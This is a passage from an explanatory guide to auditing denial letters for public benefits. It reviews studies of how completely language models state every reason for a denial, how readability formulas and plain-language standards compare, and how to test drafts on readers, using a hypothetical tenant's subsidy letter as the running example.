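Denials with several reasons were also common, making up 2,176 of 3,108 possible denials under the food-aid rules and 2,204 of 2,292 under the housing rules. These figures count every combination of facts once, however rare it is in practice, so they don't show how many real applicants are denied for several reasons. The programs also reduce each regulation to a handful of categories, and the food-aid rules cover only people who live alone.

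Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations. The standard instruction asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, and each model answered it five times per case. In one public-housing case, much like Reyes's, a family had assets over $100,000 and owned a home it could live in, and either fact barred it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, gave only the assets as the reason and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

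To score the explanations, another model (Qwen3-14B) listed the facts that each one cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand. Agreement on the cited facts was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), and the two sets of labels led to the same verdict on recourse for 95% of the explanations. In most of the disagreements, the explanation passed with the model's labels but failed with the human ones, so the published rates may be slightly too high. The check is also limited by having only one human labeller, who was the study's author.

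On the denials drawn for having several reasons, results varied widely with the kind of model:

- The five frontier models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases.
- Four mid-sized open models (27 to 32 billion parameters) ranged from 44% to 97%.
- Eleven small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) ranged from 23% to 70%.

Four open models did much better when they reasoned before answering, rising from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But every group did worse as the reasons multiplied, as these averages show:

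| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 cases. Applicants in these cases had to change 4.5 facts on average, so a writer had many chances to leave one out. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort, except for one that ran at its default. At high effort on the same cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed.

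Reyes's case has two reasons, so it should be easy for a frontier model. However, the study's prompts were all in English and didn't ask the models to be gentle. An audit log calls for plain facts, but a model that is also trying to comfort someone might leave out a reason it would otherwise have given, and the study can't show whether that happens.

### Asking for every reason

One version of the instruction included an extra sentence telling the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the denial, "not only one". Adding this sentence raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points.

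The explanations got longer, with the small models citing 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3. For ten of the eleven small models, a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the denial. A checker who asks for every reason therefore also needs to look for irrelevant ones.

Two other instructions helped less. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change barely affected recourse validity. Asking models to write to the person who made the request, at any length, raised it in nine of the eleven small models, with an average gain of 14 points across all eleven. Most of that gain seems to have come from the extra length, because it disappeared in the three models that Arunkumar V also tested with a limit of two to four sentences. If an office asks for a "short, kind note", the request for brevity may cause the model to leave out a reason.

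The best results came from giving the model the full list of reasons and asking it to explain them all. Three small models then averaged 95%. A mid-sized model fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases, when it saw the case and the outcome but not the rules. The housing office should therefore work out both of Reyes's reasons itself and put them in the prompt.

Some laws set similar requirements for senders. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, covers credit applications that lack some information but contain enough for a decision. A lender that refuses such an application on other grounds can't give "incomplete application" as the reason, which rules out the lending version of Draft C. For veterans' benefits, U.S. Code's *Decisions and notices of decisions* requires a denial notice to identify the "elements not satisfied leading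 to the denial". The plural suggests that naming one unmet condition isn't enough when there were several, although the law doesn't say "every".

Michigan Courts' *Privately Owned HUD-Subsidized Project-Based Multifamily Housing* describes a rule that gives the sender its own incentive to give every reason in the notice. When landlords in certain subsidized projects sue to evict a tenant, they must rely on grounds stated in the termination notice. Under a similar rule, the housing office couldn't bring up Reyes's income after leaving it out of Draft C.

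A letter should list every fact that would be enough on its own to bar the reader, though the Regulation B commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. That limit may be right for a credit score, where many factors each count a little. But if five facts each bar someone from public housing and her letter lists only four, she could fix those four and still be refused. A letter that can't fit all the reasons should at least say that there are more and where to get the full list.

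### Checking whether the reasons are true doesn't help

An office could ask a language model to check each draft, but the choice of question matters. Arunkumar V had three models act as judges. Each was given the rules, the case and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named as reasons would reverse the decision. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations of denials selected because they had several reasons.

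The study compares the ratings with the program's verdicts using AUROC, which is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting a tie as half. A judge who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5. Draft C's reason is true, so even a careful judge would approve it on that question. An exact computer check of whether an explanation gave a reason the rules had produced scored 0.49 on these denials, no better than chance. On denials with only one reason, the same check scored 0.93 for the small open models, because a true reason is all the applicant needs in those cases.

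When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. The better question helps a lot if the judge is good enough to answer it. An office can't tell whether its judge is good enough from the ratings alone, but staff could take 50 old denials whose reasons they have worked out by hand, delete a reason from half of the letters, and check whether the judge detects the omissions.

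For Reyes's letter, the question would be: "If Reyes changed only the facts that this letter gives as reasons, would she keep her subsidy?" The judge needs the office's rules and her file to answer this, because the letter alone doesn't show that her income matters.

### Following the advice exactly as written

A letter is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if the letter suggests a different change. For example, a letter that gives both of Reyes's reasons and then says only "Please return your form" is recourse-valid, but returning the form would not reverse the decision.

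Arunkumar V therefore ran a stricter test, which used a model to extract the specific changes each explanation proposed and then reran the decision program with exactly those changes. Of the explanations that three small models wrote to tell the person what to change, 81% to 86% proposed something definite, but following the advice reversed the decision in only 17% to 21%. Recourse validity for the same explanations was 25% to 34%.

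Advice worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation passed on recourse validity, and at most 2% of the time when it failed. Passing is therefore nearly necessary for good advice under this instruction, but far from sufficient. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Nobody has checked by hand how accurately the software identified the proposed changes, so these figures are less certain than those for recourse validity.

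Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe this gap for automated decisions in *Algorithmic Recourse*, observing that an explanation of what would have to be different shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Draft B would fail the stricter test because it gives both reasons but no advice on fixing either.

Even advice that passes the stricter test can be bad. Suppose the office's letter told Reyes to return the form and bring her income down to $3,200 a month. The program would change those two facts and report success. But Reyes no longer has the job that put her over the limit, so if she followed the advice, she might give up hours at work to fix a clerical mistake. A program that uses only the recorded $3,410 can't distinguish a person who earns too much from one whose file is wrong, so a letter should always offer the correction first: "If this figure is wrong,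 send us proof of what you earn now."

Changing one fact can also change another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender that looks at both income and time in the current job. An applicant who is told that her income is too low might move to a better-paid job, then be refused because she has just started it. A checker can look for this by asking what Reyes would have to do to act on the stated reason, and which other facts in her file that would change.

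Readers of an incomplete letter might still guess that there was another reason. Arunkumar V tested this with six language models standing in for human readers. The models read 120 denials, each with at least two unrelated reasons, and chose which facts they would change. Their choices covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials, depending on the model, when the explanation gave one reason, and in 11% to 96% when it gave all of them. Arunkumar V cautions that this isn't evidence about how people read. A tenant who knows the program well might do better, but Draft C contains no hint that Reyes's income is an issue, so she seems unlikely to think of it.

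### Denials that rest on facts nobody can change

Some people can't do anything to reverse the decision. For example, a student who already has a bachelor's degree can't get a Pell Grant, and lifetime registration as a sex offender bars a person from public housing. When Arunkumar V also held such facts fixed, no change could reverse 45% of the denials that had several reasons under the food-aid rules, 70% under the student-aid rules and 86% under the housing rules. These, too, are shares of combinations of facts, not of people.

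When a statistical model makes the decision, acting on the stated reasons can also fail to change it. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, examined one lending model in which 41.0% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing a single fact. Another 36.8% needed to change two or more, and 22.2% had no way to win approval. SHAP, a standard method for choosing which reasons to give applicants, still produced reasons for everyone. In 77.3% of cases, none of the facts it picked would have won approval if changed alone.

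An office should be sure before it tells someone that nothing she can do will change its decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check. The method lists every combination of facts that the person could reach and runs the decision on each. If any of them leads to approval, she has a way forward. If none does and the list is complete, she has no way forward. If none does but the list is incomplete, the method gives no verdict, because a combination missing from the list might lead to approval. When the decision follows a few written rules, as the housing office's does, a caseworker could do this on paper.

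It is less obvious what the letter should then say. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender could withhold the explanation from applicants who can't change the decision, and alert the model's developers or a regulator. They worry, reasonably, that a list of reasons would lead these applicants to think that changing the things listed would help. But withholding the reasons would hide mistakes, such as a wrongly recorded date of birth. It would be better to give the reason and say plainly that it can't change.

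A softened ending does the most damage when no change can help the applicant. Writing "We hope you will apply again" is cruel to someone who can't succeed, though it would be kind to someone who might. Arunkumar V did not measure whether models tell applicants when no change can help, so an office that uses a model should check this itself.

A single unchangeable reason also affects how the letter should present the others. Suppose the city paid the subsidy for five years at most, and Reyes had reached the limit. A letter that listed the form, the income and the time limit one after another would be complete, but she might spend a week collecting proof of her income for nothing. The time limit should come first, with its consequence and the date she needs to check it:

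> You have received this subsidy since 1 March 2022, and five years is the longest we can pay it. Sending your income form or correcting your income will not bring it back. If the start date is wrong, you can appeal.

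## Readability formulas and plain-language standards

The usual readability formulas give Dana Reyes's two letters nearly the same score. Software can calculate the score instantly from the letter alone, so it is tempting to make it the main test of clarity, but a checker has to know the case to find a missing reason or a wrong deadline.

### The two Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, describes a formula he developed in the early 1940s, now called Flesch Reading Ease. He reasoned that a long sentence makes the reader hold more ideas in mind before settling on a meaning, and that a long word has more parts to work out. The formula therefore uses the average length of the sentences and of the words:

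Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Flesch set 60 as the minimum for plain English and 80 for writing addressed to consumers. By his count, magazine advertisements averaged 82 and a standard car insurance policy scored 10.

In 1975 researchers working for the US Navy recalculated the formula to give an American school grade. The result, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, has the same inputs:

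Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here a lower number means easier text.

Flesch's counting rules leave out headings and signature lines, so the counts below omit "Dear Dana Reyes" and the sign-off. A figure such as "$3,410" counts as one word of one syllable. If a word has two accepted pronunciations, the shorter one counts, so "family" and "privilege" have two syllables each.

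| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 90 | 112 |
| Sentences | 6 | 10 |
| Syllables | 119 | 154 |
| Words per sentence | 15.0 | 11.2 |
| Syllables per word | 1.322 | 1.375 |
| **Reading Ease** | **79.8** | **79.1** |
| **Flesch-Kincaid grade** | **5.9** | **5.0** |

For Draft A, the Reading Ease calculation is 206.835 − 15.225 − 111.860, and the grade is 5.850 + 15.602 − 15.590.

Draft A scores slightly better on Reading Ease, while Draft B scores better on the grade formula. The rankings differ because sentence length, relative to word length, counts for nearly three times as much in the grade formula as in Reading Ease. Draft A's lead in Reading Ease is also too small to be meaningful. If "family" and "privilege" were counted as three syllables each, Draft B would lead by 78.4 to 77.9.

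Even the school grades are approximate. Flesch's own table puts both letters in the seventh-grade band, one or two years above the Flesch-Kincaid result. The formulas correctly rate both letters as easy to read, and every sentence in Draft A is easy to follow.

### How a letter can score well and say little

The formulas don't measure whether a fact is present, and vague words tend to be short, so a letter that uses "help", "change" and "may" scores as easier to read than one that uses "eligibility", "subsidy" and "automated". If Draft B told Reyes that her subsidy "may end" on 1 March instead of "will end", both of its scores would stay the same. Nor would they change if the office gave the wrong deadline, put the decision in the last line, or printed the letter in tiny grey type. *A study of the match between the stylistic difficulty of technical documents* makes the general point that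 formulas predict the difficulty that comes from a document's style, but not from its content, organization or format.

A writer can therefore improve the score without helping the reader. Flesch advises writers who want a higher score to "sprinkle periods" over long sentences, and he doesn't object to starting the new ones with "And". Two sentences in Draft A join clauses with a comma and "and". Replacing those two commas with periods lowers the draft's grade to 4.4 and raises its Reading Ease to 83.6. Draft A then scores better than Draft B on both formulas, although it still states none of the 12 facts.

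Deleting content improves the scores even more. Suppose a supervisor asks for a simpler version of Draft B, and someone cuts the second paragraph. The grade falls from 5.0 to 3.8, and Reading Ease rises from 79.1 to 88.3. The letter has lost the counted income, the limit, the missing form, the eligibility unit and the data match (facts 4 to 8 in the inventory). Reyes could no longer spot the office's mistake, but anyone judging by the scores would think the letter had improved.

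Most writers wouldn't deliberately remove the facts that let a reader challenge a decision. But those facts often come with long official names, and a writer trying to reach a target reading grade will notice those words first.

### How well scores predict comprehension

The Navy wanted a readability formula because its training texts could be too hard for its sailors. In *Derivation Of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) estimated that the average enlisted sailor read at a ninth- to tenth-grade level, while the training passages they tested averaged about twelfth grade on older formulas. They cited an Air Force study in which harder manuals were associated with more mistakes.

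To build the new formulas, the researchers gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and 18 passages from training manuals. Every fifth word of each passage was missing, and the sailors had to fill in the gaps (a *cloze test*). The researchers followed a method developed for the Army, which sets a passage's grade at the reading level where half of the readers fill in at least 35% of the gaps. Earlier research had found that a cloze score of 35% to 40% was comparable to 75% on a multiple-choice test. A grade of 5.0 therefore means that an estimated half of fifth-grade-level readers, not all of them, would understand the passage this well.

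Kincaid and colleagues report that existing formulas had a correlation of about 0.70 with schoolchildren's results on comprehension tests. The formulas therefore account for about half of the variation in those results (0.70 squared is 0.49). Kincaid and colleagues expected this share to be lower for sailors reading Navy material.

That correlation is respectable for such a crude measure and justifies some use of the formulas. But it comes from comparing texts that differ in many ways. A passage with long words is probably also about a harder subject, and shortening the words doesn't make the subject easier. So the housing office can't use the correlation to predict how much more Reyes would understand if it lowered the grade level of her letter.

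A cloze test is also a poor measure of whether a reader has learned anything new. With every fifth word missing, one line of Draft A would read "We know how ___ a secure home means ___ you and your family". Most readers could fill both gaps because the sentence is a cliché. In Draft B, one gap would fall on the "15" in "15 January", which a reader would be unlikely to guess. Draft A might well score higher because it tells the reader nothing new.

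The Wikipedia article *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests* says that formulas developed for school books ignore differences between readers and are weaker than testing a document with typical readers. Reyes may find "household" easy after years of dealing with the housing office, while a new tenant may not know whether the word includes a lodger.

### Harder letters about worse data breaches

If senders used difficult language to hide bad news, a readability score could help expose them. Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon (2019), in *An investigation of the impact of data breach severity on the readability*, looked for this in the letters that US companies must send after a data breach. They examined 512 incidents at 281 firms between 2012 and 2015. They scored the severity of each breach by the number of records, the kind of data, the source of the breach and what happened to the data afterwards,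 then measured the letters with a text-analysis program.

Letters about more severe breaches were longer and more complex, with longer words, a larger vocabulary and fewer numerical terms, such as sums and dates. With each extra point of severity, length rose by about 5% and the score for numerical terms fell by about 1.5, from an average of 27.7. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the firm's size, age and industry, and for the year and state.

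Jackson and colleagues infer that managers may be obscuring the news by making it hard to read. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that serious breaches simply take more explaining. That would account for the longer letters about severe breaches, but it fits less well with those letters having fewer numerical terms, since longer letters across the whole sample tended to contain slightly more of them.

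Other results count against deliberate concealment. When the researchers looked only at breaches rated critical or worse, severity no longer made a significant difference to the letters, although a manager should have more reason to obscure a catastrophic breach than a critical one. The effects were also small, with severity and basic facts about the firm together explaining only 3% to 6% of the variation in each measure. The study examined only the letters, so it provides no evidence of what managers intended or what customers understood.

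Softened letters may have the opposite problem. A breach letter full of long words would score badly and attract attention, whereas in Draft A short, friendly sentences obscure the news. The finding about numbers is more useful to a checker, because numbers can be left out of either kind of letter. Draft B has seven amounts and dates in figures, and Draft A has none.

### What language models drop when they simplify

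A model can rewrite an office's letter in simpler language and lower its reading grade level within seconds. Two studies from 2025 suggest that the model may also shorten the content.

Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words that have more than one meaning. GPT-4o mini, for example, explained "bat" as both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, but mentioned only the animal when asked for simple language. The researchers counted an answer as complete if it gave every meaning, said that there were others, or asked which one the user had in mind. The ranges below cover the five models:

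| Instruction | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word | 8.9 to 10.8 | 69% to 84% |
| Define it "in simple language" | 7.2 to 8.8 | 22% to 44% |
| Explain it "like I am 5 years old" | 4.0 to 5.5 | 1% to 16% |

The models wrote more simply but lost most of their completeness. Reminding them that some words have several meanings recovered much of it. For Llama 4 Maverick, the reminder raised the "simple language" result by 39 percentage points and the result for a five-year-old by 51 points. This resembles Arunkumar V's finding that models gave more of the reasons for a denial when told to name them all.

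A word's second meaning is different from a fact in a decision record, and a model rewriting a finished letter has the facts in its input. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *Making Knowledge Accessible*, studied a task closer to rewriting such a letter. They had two mid-sized models simplify biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence, explicitly told them not to summarize, and compared the results with versions written by human experts.

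The Flesch-Kincaid formula rated both models' versions as easier to read than the experts', with average grades of 11.8 and 11.5 against 12.7. But the experts made the abstracts about 9% longer, while the models made them 15% to 17% shorter. The ranking reversed under the Dale-Chall formula, which checks words against a list of 3,000 familiar ones. It rated the experts' versions at grade 9.4 and the models' at over 12.

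Shorter text may still include everything important, but the researchers didn't check which facts remained. One model matched the experts on a general measure of similarity in meaning. However, such a measure might barely change if a letter left out one date, and Reyes could lose her March payment because of that omission.

Neither study tested prompts that named a particular grade, so they don't show how accurately a model would meet a request for sixth-grade text. The models they used are also well behind current ones. An office can measure the grade of a rewritten letter itself. It then needs to check the letter against the fact inventory again, because the rewrite may have lost some of the 12 facts in the draft.

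### What plain-language standards require

Official standards differ in how much they cover beyond word and sentence length, and in whether they are based on the text itself or on how well readers can use it.

**The Social Security Administration's notice rules test the text.** The agency pays US pensions and disability benefits, and its *What is Readability?* (2015) tells staff to write notices at a sixth- to eighth-grade level and check them with the Flesch-Kincaid test. Sentences should average no more than 15 to 20 words, and paragraphs should have no more than seven lines. Notices should also use plain language meant for the average reader, not for lawyers. Both of Reyes's letters meet the length limits and score slightly below sixth grade, so a supervisor who checked only the numbers would approve Draft A.

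The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to use writing that is "clear, concise, well-organized" and suited to the subject and audience. According to Digital.gov's *Requirements for plain writing*, executive branch agencies must use plain writing in new and substantially revised documents, train their staff and publish a yearly compliance report. The law covers letters about federal benefits, but it wouldn't apply to a letter from Reyes's city housing office.

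The Plain Writing Act is still in force, although its guidance has changed. The government's budget office had told agencies to follow the Federal Plain Language Guidelines. Center for Plain Language's *The federal plain language guidelines are missing* reports that these disappeared when their website closed. The address now leads to a different set of guides, which the Center calls useful but not equivalent. The Center's *Brief History of the U.S. Federal Plain Language Movement* dates the change to September 2025 and reports that an archive holds the old material. Agencies still report on their compliance, as in the health department's *2026 Plain Writing Act Compliance Report*.

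An agency can meet these duties without finding out whether anyone understood its letters. For *A Study of the Plain Writing Act of 2010*, Kerr (2014) interviewed federal writers and members of the public who use government documents. Users generally preferred the plain versions and said they were more inclined to do what a document asked when they understood it. But Kerr argues that plain writing is a matter of style, too subjective to legislate, and that usability would be a better measure.

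**The Clear Communication Index covers more than readability formulas do.** The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed this checklist of 20 yes-or-no items for health materials. In the user guide, CDC (2014) calls readability formulas inadequate because they mechanically count syllables and sentences. Eleven of the Index's items apply to all materials, including whether the text has one main message and puts it at the top. The other nine cover recommended behavior, numbers and risk, three each, and a rater skips any group that doesn't apply. Each item earns 1 or 0, and a text passes if it earns at least 90% of the available points.

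On a fairly strict reading, Draft B earns four of the 11 core points. It has a main message, places it in the first paragraph, tells Reyes about appealing, and uses the active voice for both. It also earns all three points for numbers, for a total of 7 out of 14, or 50%. It loses points because it has no picture, headings, bullet points or visual emphasis, doesn't explain the term "automated data match", leaves the appeal deadline out of the first paragraph, and doesn't say what the office has not confirmed. Draft A uses familiar words and perhaps has a call to action, so it earns one or two of the 11 core points, or 9% or 18%.

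The Index therefore distinguishes between the letters, which the formulas could not do, mainly because it requires a main message. But the rater has to identify that message, and a rater who took it from Draft A might choose "our caring team is always glad to talk". Raters avoid this mistake if they take the main message from the decision record before opening the draft.

A letter with a perfect score could still leave out the $3,410. The guide advises writers to delete unnecessary numbers, and someone who didn't know why Reyes needed that figure might delete it. The evidence behind the Index has a related gap. *The CDC Clear Communication Index Is an Evidence-Based Approach to Clarity* says its developers started with over 200 factors that affect clarity and finished with two online surveys. One of their research questions was whether audiences "react more positively" to messages that follow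 the criteria, but people may react positively to a letter they have misunderstood. The user guide warns that the Index can't replace testing the material with its intended audience. The same is true of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool.

ISO 24495-1, *Plain language* (2023), is the international standard behind the four questions asked of each fact in Reyes's letter. It says that plain language is about how successfully readers can use a document, not about "mechanical measures such as readability formulas". Following its guidelines on content, structure and wording makes success likely, but according to the standard, only evaluation can ensure it. It recommends evaluating a document during drafting, then with readers, and again once people are using it.

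The ISO standard also addresses the fault in Draft A. The final draft that ISO put to a vote in February 2023 tells authors not to "hide or leave out content that readers need to know". It also tells them to consider the reader's emotional state and use a respectful tone. So an office could not cite the standard's advice on tone as a reason to drop the appeal deadline. But the standard is voluntary, and an organization that adopts only its wording advice skips the part that involves readers.

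### Where a readability score fits in an audit

A readability score is most useful after the draft has passed the check against the fact inventory, because the checker can then compare two versions that state the same facts and look more closely at the harder one. A letter that scores at grade 5 moves on to the next check, but if it scores at grade 11, someone should find out why before it goes to Reyes.

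Scoring each sentence separately gives the writer more information, but the results need judgement. The highest-graded sentence in Draft B is "Our eligibility unit made this decision," which scores 14.3 because its six words have 14 syllables. Changing it to "We made this decision" would cut the grade to 3.7 but would also remove the name that Reyes needs when she calls. The checker should keep the name and perhaps explain it. A sentence that scores badly because it has 40 words and three conditions is a much better candidate for rewriting.

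An office that sends thousands of letters can also use the scores to monitor its templates and its drafting model. It should record the word count and the number of amounts and dates alongside the grade. If the average grade drops after a software update but the letters keep their length, amounts and dates, the writing has probably become simpler. If the amounts and dates disappear too, someone should compare a sample of the letters with the decision records.

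## Testing drafts on human readers

The most direct way to find out whether Draft B informs people like Dana Reyes is to give it to some of them and ask what they understood. But even Draft A can pass a carelessly designed comprehension test.

### Why asking for opinions doesn't work

Asking readers whether a letter was clear, or which of two versions they prefer, is the easiest test, but the answers can mislead. Veterans had complained that the US Department of Veterans Affairs' replies to their benefit requests were confusing, and officials thought a clearer letter might reduce appeals. Lightner, Fuller and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness and User Satisfaction from a Usability Evaluation of a Veterans Benefits Letter*, compared the original with three redesigns. Veterans greatly preferred two of the redesigns, but the measures of how well the letters worked showed no statistically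 significant difference. Anyone who had asked only about preferences would have reported a large improvement. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the four letters were equally clear, since a test can miss a real difference.

Counting appeals would also be a poor measure. Readers of Draft A might file very few, because they wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

Text from language models can create the same gap between opinion and understanding. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which readers rated model-written summaries of medical research about as highly as human-written ones but understood them less well.

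Readers can also be wrong about whether they understood. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* (Coleman and Lin, 2026) cites research showing that patients misunderstand medical terms even when they say they know them. Reyes would have even less reason to doubt her understanding of Draft A, because every sentence in it is easy.

### Six test designs

Testers have several ways to check whether readers understood a draft without relying on the readers' own judgment, but each can make the draft look better than it is.

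| Design | What it measures | How it can flatter a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall: the tester takes the letter away and asks for everything the reader remembers | What stays with her after reading | If the tester scores recall against the letter, a letter with little in it is easy to recall in full |
| Open questions with the letter in hand | Whether she can find a fact and explain it | The question reveals that the fact exists, and she can copy out a sentence she doesn't understand |
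| Paraphrase, or "teach-back": she explains the letter in her own words | What she thinks it means | An accurate paraphrase of a vague sentence is just as vague |
| Multiple choice | Whether she recognises the right answer | She can guess, and the options may supply a fact that the letter leaves out |
| Fill-in-the-gap (cloze) | How well she can predict the wording | Clichés are easy to complete |
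| Timed search for a fact | How fast she finds something she is looking for | At home, nobody tells her to look |

A tester can avoid several of these problems by writing the questions and expected answers from the fact inventory before opening the draft. If a reader of Draft A says, "They've done a review and my help might change," that answer scores zero against the inventory, even though it is an excellent paraphrase of the letter.

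It is harder to decide whether readers should keep the letter while they answer questions. Letting them look at it is realistic, because Reyes will have her letter at home and can reread it. But she will reread it only if her first impression is that something is wrong. A tester can check both the first impression and what readers understand with the letter in front of them by asking one general question from memory, then handing the letter back for the remaining questions.

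Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, tested people in their large experiment both with and without the text available to look back at. Accuracy was up to about nine percentage points lower without it. In their pilot studies, long texts changed the task from understanding to searching, and people on a survey website typed answers too short to score, perhaps because they wanted to finish quickly. The researchers switched to short texts and multiple choice. An office could instead have someone ask the questions aloud, since an interviewer can follow a short answer with "What do you mean by that?"

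When the real document is long, readers have to search for the decision. Chianne D., in Florida, had to get to page eight of her notice to find it, and a timed search test would have shown how many people never got that far. In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) compared the European Union's fixed template for medicine leaflets with a revised one, using readers' ability to find information as their main measure. Draft B is too short for a search test to be of much use.

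### A question set for the subsidy letter

The test readers don't know what Reyes knows, so each first gets a card: "Three people live in your home. You get $640 a month towards your rent. One of your jobs ended in December, and you have earned less since then." The tester then asks six questions. The reader answers the first from memory and the others with the letter in hand.

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
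|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is this letter telling you? | My rent subsidy ends on 1 March | It ends, but with no date or the wrong one | My support is under review, or may change |
| 2. What will happen if you do nothing? | The $640 stops on 1 March, and after 4 March I can't appeal | Only one of these | They will write again, or nothing will happen |
| 3. Why is this happening? | They counted $3,410 a month, the limit for three people is $3,200, and my income form didn't arrive | One reason only, or "income too high" without the figures | A routine review |
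| 4. Does everything in the letter match your situation? If not, who could correct it? | The income looks too high, perhaps because of my old job, and the eligibility unit could correct it | Notices the income but doesn't know whom to tell | Yes, or I can't tell |
| 5. What would you do next, by when, and where would you send it? | Appeal before 1 March, to the hearings office at its address | Appeal, but by 4 March or with no address | Send only the form, or call for a chat |
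| 6. Suppose your appeal arrives on 2 March. What happens to your March payment? | It stops, but the office will still hear my appeal | It stops, and my appeal is too late | It continues |

The most open questions come first because the later ones reveal information. Question 6 reveals that Reyes can appeal, and even question 3 hints that something has happened. Question 2 is the most useful of the six for testing a softened letter. A reader can answer question 1 by repeating "my housing support may be changing" without interpreting it, but to say what happens if she does nothing, she has to decide what the sentence means for her.

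The tester should write down wrong answers word for word as well as scoring them, because a reader who says "I don't know" to question 6 might phone the office, while one who is sure that the payment continues will not.

Nobody can get full marks on question 5 from Draft B, because the draft omits the hearings office's address. The question is still fair to include, since the test measures the letter rather than its readers, and a low score shows that the letter left out the address.

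The tester should also use the letter as it will arrive, on the office's own paper, because a reader who suspects a scam may throw the letter away even if they understand it. People who tested election forms for the Center for Civic Design said "over and over" that a form needed a seal to look official.

### A test of model-written discharge letters

Hospital patients in Germany go home with a discharge letter, which doctors write mainly for other doctors. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, tested whether readers learned more from versions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had rewritten for patients. Their design was close to the question set above. Readers answered open questions with the letter in view and were told to use their own words.

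The readers were 48 actors whom two universities had trained to play patients. Each read both letters for one of three cases (high blood pressure, diabetes or diabetic kidney disease). Half started with the standard letter and half with GPT-4's. This crossover design matters because people did slightly better on their second attempt, whichever letter they were reading.

For each case, four physicians had listed 24 safety-related points, such as medication changes and warning signs. Two clinicians, who were not told which letter an answer came from, scored each point as fully stated, partly stated or missing. They agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.97).

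| | Standard letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Missed | 34.8% | 24.3% |

The rewritten letters helped, but readers still missed about a quarter of the points with the letter in front of them. The gain was largest for medication, where the share of points fully stated rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. It was much smaller for preventing complications, which often meant connecting a warning sign to an action. Of the six points that at least half of the readers missed, five required understanding, not just finding a fact. The most similar sentence in Reyes's letter is the one saying that payments continue *if* she appeals before 1 March, so a tester should expect readers to have trouble with it.

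These percentages don't count omissions, the worst fault in a rewrite because readers can't learn the missing points from the letter. GPT-4's letters left out five of the 72 points across the three cases. The researchers excluded those five from the scoring for both letters, so the omissions did not lower GPT-4's score.

Holderried and colleagues report that the overall pattern was the same when they included all 72 points. But a rough calculation suggests that excluding five of them makes the letters look better than they were. About 16 people read each case, so the five points would add about 80 misses to the 261 that the researchers counted, raising the share of points missed from 24.3% to about 30%. If readers of the standard letter did as well on those five points as on the others, GPT-4's lead in points fully stated would shrink from about seven percentage points to four.

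The readers took the test between May and September 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model might well drop fewer points. The comparison also favored the rewritten letters, because the standard letter wasn't written for patients. The rewriting was meant to make the letters clear, so the study can't show what happens when a model rewrites them to be gentle.

### Multiple-choice tests of simplified texts

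An earlier experiment let readers report an omission themselves. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, gave 112 native English speakers short news passages. Some read the originals, some read versions simplified by a person, and others read the output of one of nine automatic systems. Each person read six passages and answered three questions on each. Across all the readers, every version of the texts was tested with the same 180 questions, which came from an existing reading test.

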